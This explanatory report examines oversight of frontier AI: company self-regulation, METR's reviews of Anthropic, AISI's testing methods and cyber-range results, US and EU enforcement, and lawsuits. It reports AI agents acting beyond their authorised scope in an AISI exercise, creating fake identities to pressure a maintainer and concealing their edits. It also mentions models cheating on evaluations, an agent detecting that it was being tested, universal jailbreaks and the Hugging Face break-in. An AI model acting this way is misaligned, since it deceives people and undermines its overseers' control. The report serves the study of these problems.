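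Anthropic has also made some costly choices. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Amodei and the safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei's examples include supporting a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, putting strict biological safeguards on models, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin pointed to deals for $500 billion of computing power and to a revised safety policy in which Anthropic dropped its promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility.

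That last example weakens the argument that companies can be trusted to regulate themselves, because a promise to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive. Amodei thinks the race to the top works better if the careful company is in the lead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example therefore encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that even Anthropic's standard of safety is far too low.

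### What companies study and leave out

If companies mostly pay for research that benefits them, they should publish more on problems that affect their products than on harm to everyone else. The study by Strauss and colleagues is a partial test of this, covering 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, including 1,178 on safety and reliability. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and problems. They split credit for each paper by where its authors worked, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half an OpenAI paper.

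| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI research | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medical uses | 9 | 53 |
| Financial uses | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Behavioural problems, such as persuasion and flattery | 6 | 16 |

The high-risk areas, including a few not in the table, together made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Accuracy was the exception to the general pattern, accounting for about 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of university papers. Paying customers notice when a model makes up facts or writes faulty code, but they have less reason to care if it helps someone else spread false stories. None of the papers on behavioural problems was about addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

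This fits the public-good argument, but the numbers are small and keyword searches miss papers that use other words. The study also counts only published work, and a company may do a lot of research on misinformation without publishing any of it. Universities, which have no product to protect, neglected these areas nearly as much, so commercial incentives cannot be the whole explanation.

Strauss and colleagues also blame a philosophy, common among alignment researchers, that puts low-probability catastrophes ahead of everyday harm from AI products. They considered this focus on the model itself too speculative, but it looks more sensible after the break-ins of summer 2026. Companies were right to study alignment, but they should also have done more research on how their products affect people.

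Published research may also become a worse guide to what companies know. The study found some evidence that publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back results for competitive reasons. When a company keeps a safety result secret, its rivals have to repeat the work or do without the result.

### What outsiders can see

Independent researchers could fill some of these gaps if companies shared their usage logs, incident reports and test results. Strauss and colleagues say that partnerships with universities usually give narrow access and require the company's approval before publication. They propose several levels of access instead. Verified academics would get limited samples of data, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The law would protect companies from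 some liability for what they disclosed, since people suing a company could also use its logs.

Anthropic has gone further for a few chosen evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't release the evidence to everyone because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive.

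METR's work on Anthropic's August risk report shows why access matters. Anthropic had raised its own rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the internal version of the report before employee-like access began. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

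The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have known this. Anthropic could have blocked the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

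The next assessment involved better access but more secrecy. In November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

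Outside evaluators can be useful even before they publish anything. Anthropic's first scan for the Claude incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that involved internet access. The company found the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR, and they led it to the fourth incident.

Better access won't help much if nobody knows how to interpret the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "auditing" safety claims is premature, and wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that other researchers can develop standards.

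The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to the companies, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR's criticisms of the August report suggest that these ties have not stopped it from reaching unwelcome conclusions. METR's lack of authority is a harder objection to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

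## How do government institutes test models, and what have they found?

The British and American governments both test leading AI models before release, with the developers' consent. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes many of its results, which in 2026 showed a steep rise in models' ability to break into computer networks. The American arrangement is newer and relies on classified tests, so outsiders know much less about it.

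### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government launched AISI at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes an early team of two dozen researchers. By July 2026, AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). Several of its leaders used to work for the companies it tests. AISI's website states that the chief technology officer led the governance team at OpenAI, and that the interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency.

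AISI had a budget of £66 million in the financial year 2025/26. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 to maintain its current operations. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Spread over the last three years of that plan, the new money would raise the annual budget by two-thirds. AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. These are large resources for a public research body, but AISI's yearly budget is smaller than the cost of developing one leading model.

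The major developers have signed access agreements with AISI. The agreements are voluntary because AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

### How a test runs

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out the institute's method in October 2024. AISI called it a work in progress, but the basic sequence is useful for understanding the results:

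1. Staff work out how a model could contribute to serious harm, for instance by helping an inexperienced attacker break into a power company. They then design tasks that measure the abilities involved.
2. They write down the tasks, the scoring rules and the form of the conclusions before they get the model. This is called preregistration. It makes it harder to adjust a test to suit the result, and it saves time when a release is close.
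3. The company provides access to the version it plans to release and, ideally, to a "helpful-only" version, which has no training to refuse dangerous requests. AISI also wants to be able to switch off the filters around the model and to train it further.
4. Automated tests look for possible problems across many areas. They take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting.
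5. If the model seems to have made a worrying advance, specialists spend another week or two on it, writing better prompts and inventing new attacks. The largest advances call for several weeks of work by outside experts and sometimes a trial with human volunteers.
6. AISI reports its findings to the company before release, so that the company has a chance to strengthen its safeguards.

The helpful-only version matters because a refusal hides what a model can do. If a model declines to write malicious code, the tester learns something about its safeguards but very little about its skill. Anyone who bypassed the safeguards, or removed them after stealing the weights, could use the model's full skill.

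Testers also have to get the model's best performance. They try different prompts, connect the model to other software and give it several attempts. To avoid overstating the model's ability, they develop these techniques on one set of tasks and measure the result on another. A second AI model often marks written answers, using a scheme that experts wrote. AISI compares this model's marks with those of human experts.

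In 2024 AISI thought the science was too immature for an outside test to certify a model as safe. A test can reveal a dangerous ability, but if it finds none, the testers may just not have tried hard enough.

### Inspect

AISI writes its tests in Inspect, a software framework it released for free in spring 2024. The evaluator supplies the tasks, the tools the model may use and a scoring method. Inspect then runs the model on the tasks and records what the model does. In a typical cybersecurity task, the evaluator hides a piece of text on a target computer and the model succeeds if it finds the text, so scoring is automatic.

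Because Inspect is open source, another institute can run the same test and check whether it gets the same result. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the US. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the standard tool for the industry, which would lower costs for new testing firms. However, a mistake in a common tool could affect the results of everyone who uses it.

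AISI has since released related tools. Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work through a long record, and optstop saves computing power by ending a test once the estimates are precise enough.

### Results on hacking

AISI measures models' hacking skills partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small company with weak defences. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later version in six.

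AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it without human help.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network, which AISI built with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. The network has separate sections for corporate work, management and research. It encrypts or signs internal traffic, runs attack-detection software on each machine, and reserves a computer for administrators. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted way in. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research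 section.

| Range | What it simulates | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
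| Zero Energy | Well-defended company | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Well-defended company | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | Well-defended company | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Antipov (2026) gives the count for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* and adds that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges.

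How much does this say about real companies? The models had several advantages:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI puts on the public versions.
- Nobody was watching the network. In a real company, security staff would have had 15 hours to notice a typical attack.
- One of the standard Windows protections was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the set-up of a router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

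Zero Energy is also smaller and tidier than most real networks, with no cloud services, old equipment or real users. Some of these differences probably helped the models, but others may have made the task harder, since old equipment and careless users give attackers extra ways in. AISI did not measure how much better a model would do with a skilled human directing it. The result is good evidence of how fast the models are improving, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, but these limitations mean it is not an estimate of how often a real attack would succeed.

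### What can distort a score

A model's score depends on how much computing the tester allows. AISI reported in July 2026 that raising the limit on an agent's computing changed its measured ability and how fast frontier models appeared to improve. Tests with low limits may therefore understate the danger, and MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". On Zero Energy, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. A tester who had stopped each run at 10 million tokens would probably have recorded mostly failures.

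In July, AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer by an unintended route can get a score that overstates its skill, so evaluators have to read the records of what it did as well as count its successes.

Another difficulty is that a model may work out that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If an agent can learn this much, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

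### Results on safeguards

AISI also tests how well safeguards withstand attacks. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports on an evaluation of 22 anonymised models, with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or get them to perform illicit tasks. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or roughly one for every 29 attempts, and every model was vulnerable. Even at this fairly low rate, a determined attacker who keeps trying may succeed within a few minutes.

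In February 2026 AISI described an automated method for attacking the best-defended systems. It produces universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that an attacker can reuse to get round a model's safeguards on many different requests.

Attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of models have had more mixed results. In October AISI tested open-weight protein models whose developer had removed hazardous material from the training data. The filtering was effective and did little damage to the models' other abilities. Further training could sometimes undo it, however, which is a serious limitation because anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model.

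Test findings are most useful when the developer can still act on them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

### The American testing unit

The US set up its AI Safety Institute soon after Britain's. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

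The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American unit's name in 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Between July and October 2026 it became CAISSI, in line with the federal government's new term for AI. NIST also changed the title of its main AI web page to *Super intelligence*.

The unit's work has changed along with its name. The administration first scrapped AI security reviews that it considered too burdensome. It began to reconsider, Cybersecurity Dive reports, after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious weaknesses in software. The unit then received models to evaluate under new voluntary agreements, though it was unclear what standards it would use. In July, the unit and AISI jointly found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading American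 closed models.

A unit that one administration created can lose its role under the next. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would establish the center in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal basis would make the center harder to close or redirect, but would not by itself give it power over companies.

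### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a separate process for models with strong hacking abilities. The decisive role in it belongs to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) sets out how the process works:

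1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities.
2. The director of the NSA sets the standard that makes a model powerful enough to need special treatment.
3. The director also decides whether a particular model meets the standard. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. Developers that take part are asked to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
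5. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, ahead of its general release.

The last step gives defenders a head start. An electricity company could use the new model to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before criminals can use the model to look for them. Thirty days should be enough for the first two levels of testing in AISI's method, but might not be enough for the third, which may take several weeks. The process is voluntary, so it doesn't cover developers that decline to take part.

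The framework is also hard to judge from outside. The administration finalised it on 3 August and invited companies to discuss it the next day. The official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In October the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, noted that there was still no public definition of a covered model or public list of what a company must do to become a trusted partner.

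The group's main criticism is that the director alone sets and applies the standard, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model will be released without the extra checks, and if it is too low, developers will wait up to a month needlessly. The lack of criteria for partners is also a problem, because early access to a powerful model could be worth a lot of money and a company left out cannot tell whether the reason was security, an oversight or favouritism.

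Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed public test of hacking skills could teach attackers what to attempt, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the tests may stay classified, and proposes that research centres with cleared staff, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards while federal agencies still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

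These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, so they are more independent than an auditor hired by a company. They are less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They could still find technical errors, but they might be reluctant to challenge the NSA publicly. Publishing the criteria for partners would be easier and less risky, because a company can know what qualifies it for early access without knowing how the NSA tests a model.

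### Are public bodies better testers?

Government testers do not sell models, so they lose no revenue when a model does badly. They can also use classified information about how real attackers work, and ask intelligence and security agencies to check a test's design. A public institute can give competing companies' models the same test with the safeguards switched off. OpenAI is unlikely to give Anthropic such access, or to accept Anthropic's judgment of the results.

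AISI still has interests, even though it has no product. DSIT, which runs AISI, also promotes British AI businesses and tries to attract investment in data centres. Growth is the first priority listed in DSIT's annual report. AISI also depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it criticises. Its published results do not appear lenient towards any of them, but the public sees only what AISI chooses to publish.

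Governments can also obstruct each other's testers, as the White House did for 17 days in autumn 2026. Public testers can make dangerous mistakes too, as AISI did that summer.

### AISI's own security incident

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents had gone beyond a hacking exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff stopped all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

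The exercise compared two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten of those runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent created fake identities and used them to press a human maintainer to approve the code. When challenged in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

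| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in about a fifth of its runs, but that figure is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. The runs also influenced each other, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

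AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of a sealed environment. It had also turned off the companies' filters, as it often does to measure a model's full ability. Some of the instructions contained errors that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in other runs where the instructions were correct. AISI admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved.

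Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the summer's incidents, including those at the companies, shared this failure. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, agreed about the monitoring but called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, disputed that the agents had gone rogue, since people had built them to find security flaws and then asked them to hack.

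Mitchell's point explains some of what happened, but not the fake identities. AISI had asked the agents to attack a simulated network, which did not involve deceiving a stranger. It had not forbidden them to do so because it did not think models with alignment training needed to be told.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to limit internet access more tightly, monitor each test as it ran, and review how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made all three changes and could resume most of its work. AISI also planned an outside review by METR. In September, AISI had looked for similar behaviour in simulations and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models.

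The incident weakens any claim that government laboratories are naturally safer places for dangerous tests. AISI made much the same mistakes as the companies. It published the number of runs, the models involved and its own errors, which lets other testers learn from them. But this disclosure was voluntary, and AISI declined Scientific American's requests for an interview. Public bodies that test dangerous models need outside inspection for the same reason that companies do.

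### From testing models to advising on their development

The incidents of summer 2026 also showed that government tests that begin shortly before a model's release come too late to prevent some accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) addresses what companies do earlier in development. AISI published these proposals on 12 October, after the prime minister told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely. According to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026), the proposals cover gaps in how frontier models are trained and evaluated. AISI wants to develop the practices with companies and partners such as CAISSI, and thinks they could later inform formal technical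 standards.

Two American agencies, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, also published guidance that week on keeping models inside their test environments. Johnson (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed advice on the subject in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

Both documents are voluntary, and AISI stated that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers. This makes it easier for companies to share what went wrong in their laboratories, which AISI needs to know to give good advice. It also lets a company in a hurry ignore the advice, even though a failure inside its laboratory can harm people who have never used its products.

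## What can a public body do when a company refuses?

A testing institute that relies on consent can do very little when a company refuses to share a model. A regulator that enforces a binding duty can demand access and fine the company. Other authorities, such as consumer protection agencies, can act after a model has caused harm, often under laws that are not about AI. The EU has the strongest binding powers over the developers of advanced models, but it has been able to use them only since August 2026.

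### How AISI lost access

In July 2026 the US administration was already deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Its dispute with Britain's AISI followed in September:

- **By 9 September:** Anthropic had made Claude Mythos 5.1 available to some American organisations without giving it to AISI. This was the first time that AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.
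- **22 September:** Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that AISI would not get these models either.
- **24 September:** The news site Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.
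- **25 September:** A British official confirmed the report.
- **11 October:** The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was actually longer, because AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 at least two weeks before the first report.

The White House wanted to secure American systems first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official said this was "because they're American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model. Letting American defenders go first makes some sense, but AISI's tests are most useful before release, and three of the new models were already on sale when Politico published its report.

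Anthropic appears to have followed the White House's request, though it was not an order. The request would have been hard to ignore because, as Stan notes, the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company that depends on one government's goodwill may not be free to keep a voluntary agreement with another.

AISI had few ways to respond. It can usually test a model after release like any other customer, though with the safeguards on and too late to influence the launch. It could not do even that with Mythos 5.1, which was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". A British law requiring access would have given AISI a stronger claim, but Anthropic would have had to choose between British law and the White House. The Straits Times describes the October reversal as allowing American developers to share models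 early, so they can still refuse.

Meanwhile, the American tester METR did get access to Mythos 5.1, for 10 business days under an unpaid agreement, and assessed the model's ability to do AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. METR relied mainly on this information and ran only a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR then approved the final text. A company that consents can therefore give a tester a lot of inside information, but it decides who receives it and has some influence over what the public reads. METR's assessment also could not replace AISI's tests of hacking ability, because it covered AI research.

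### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models with capabilities advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than a certain amount of compute. Article 55 requires developers to test these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Developers must also assess the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

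The developer can do all of this testing itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the EU does not require an outside tester. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply.

The difference from Britain is that the AI Office can check. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, sets out its powers by article of the Act:

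| Article | What the AI Office can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order the company to correct a problem, and if necessary take the model off the market |
| 101 | Fine the company |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion, which is more than most leading models cost to develop. Refusing a request for information can itself bring a fine, and the rules apply wherever the company is based, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

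The European Commission's *Article 92* page states that the AI Office can appoint independent experts and ask to see a model's source code. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, a draft of the detailed rules also listed internal access, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. Under the draft, the Commission would have to specify in each decision what it wanted and on what conditions. AISI asks for some of the same things but has to accept whatever the company offers.

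The EU's powers cover companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only in the US. The AI Office would probably have found it hard to demand the model, even though a hacking tool used in the US could affect computers in Europe.

### How far has enforcement gone?

Developers' duties under the EU's AI Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the last weeks before that date. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, criticised Europe's "silence" about it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The Act already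 required developers to report serious incidents, though lawyers could dispute whether the break-in was one. The EU's regulator still seems to have found out at the same time as the public.

On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents developers in dealings with the AI Office, had found the office's approach "very cooperative" during the grace period. The new requests show that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. Enforcement appears to have gone no further by early December.

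Staffing may limit the AI Office's enforcement. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). AISI, which has no enforcement powers, has about three times as many technical staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

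The AI Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and METR has a contract to help it assess the risk of losing control of a model. The office has also opened a channel for people who work with developers to report violations anonymously, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. This channel may become one of its most useful tools, because a regulator can only demand a document if it has some reason to think the document exists.

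### Do other countries compel developers?

Very few do. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty "AI middle powers", which are countries or blocs with a sizeable market or regulatory influence but no frontier developer of their own. The sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, India, South Korea, Brazil and Kenya. The researchers worked in four stages between June and July 2026:

1. They searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and read the original texts instead of summaries.
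2. They kept the 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or addressed risks specific to it.
3. They looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Each relevant section of a document normally counted as one provision. For each, they recorded who had to do what, when, and with what legal force.
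4. If a full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded a confirmed absence.

AI helped to extract much of the text, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

Of the 382 provisions the researchers found, 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18, together more than half. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own. Britain had 12, all in laws on online safety or crime, and none put a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

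Binding duties to evaluate a model are rarer still. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, only six were in binding law, and only four of those required anyone to carry out an evaluation. Within the sample, only the EU and South Korea appear to impose a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU does so, but its detailed findings identify such a duty in Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act of 2025.

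Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but the EU's is the only one that can act on what it finds. Countries have mostly built the laboratories first and left the legal duties for later. Of the 136 evaluation provisions, 90 also allow or expect organisations to assess themselves, while only 30 mention an independent third party.

The 22% figure counts provisions, so a sweeping duty on every developer has the same weight as a minor rule for courts. The researchers also took some of their categories from the AI Act itself, which makes the EU look more complete than it might under another scheme. The study covers what documents require and doesn't examine what companies do.

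Japan has no binding law in the sample, but an expert told the researchers that Japanese companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Japan also requires testing of the generative AI its government buys, so a supplier that refuses can lose the sale. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance risks its licence. A government can therefore put pressure on companies without a law on AI, but mostly on those that already want something from it. A foreign developer with no interest in government contracts has less to lose.

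### Acting after harm

When nobody can make a company submit to testing, existing laws may still apply once something has gone wrong. Many rules on AI also can't be enforced until somebody attempts a banned use. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 ban a particular use of AI, and only 24 ban a capability, which a regulator can test for before release.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation had begun that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic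 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The FTC can legally compel companies to provide information by subpoena, so it does not depend on their goodwill as AISI and METR do. It could also give voluntary promises some legal force, because a company that advertises safeguards it does not have may be deceiving its customers. But the FTC looks for violations of consumer protection law, which is a narrower question than whether a model is dangerous, since a developer could be honest with customers about a model that is too dangerous to release.

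California took a more direct route and sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). If the state wins, other developers will have a strong financial reason to secure their tests, even where no law specifies how. The case may also make internal documents public, even if the state loses.

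Europe has also used a law not written for AI developers. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images linked to its Grok tool appeared on the platform. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) adds that the EU has since banned AI systems that generate such images without consent, effective 2 December.

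As these cases show, the main attraction of acting after harm is that authorities don't have to wait for a new law. They can also work from what has already happened, whereas a tester has to predict what a model might do. The drawback is delay. California filed its suit four months after the break-in, and a judgment could take years. A court can order a company to pay for a broken database, but neither payment nor a court order would reverse the harm from a biological attack.

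### Does compulsion make companies less candid?

A company that could be fined over its answers will probably have its lawyers check them first, and may then supply only what the regulator requested. Testers who rely on the company's consent can have franker conversations, and sometimes learn things they would not have known to ask for. For example, METR saw evidence in Anthropic's internal risk report that was missing from the public version.

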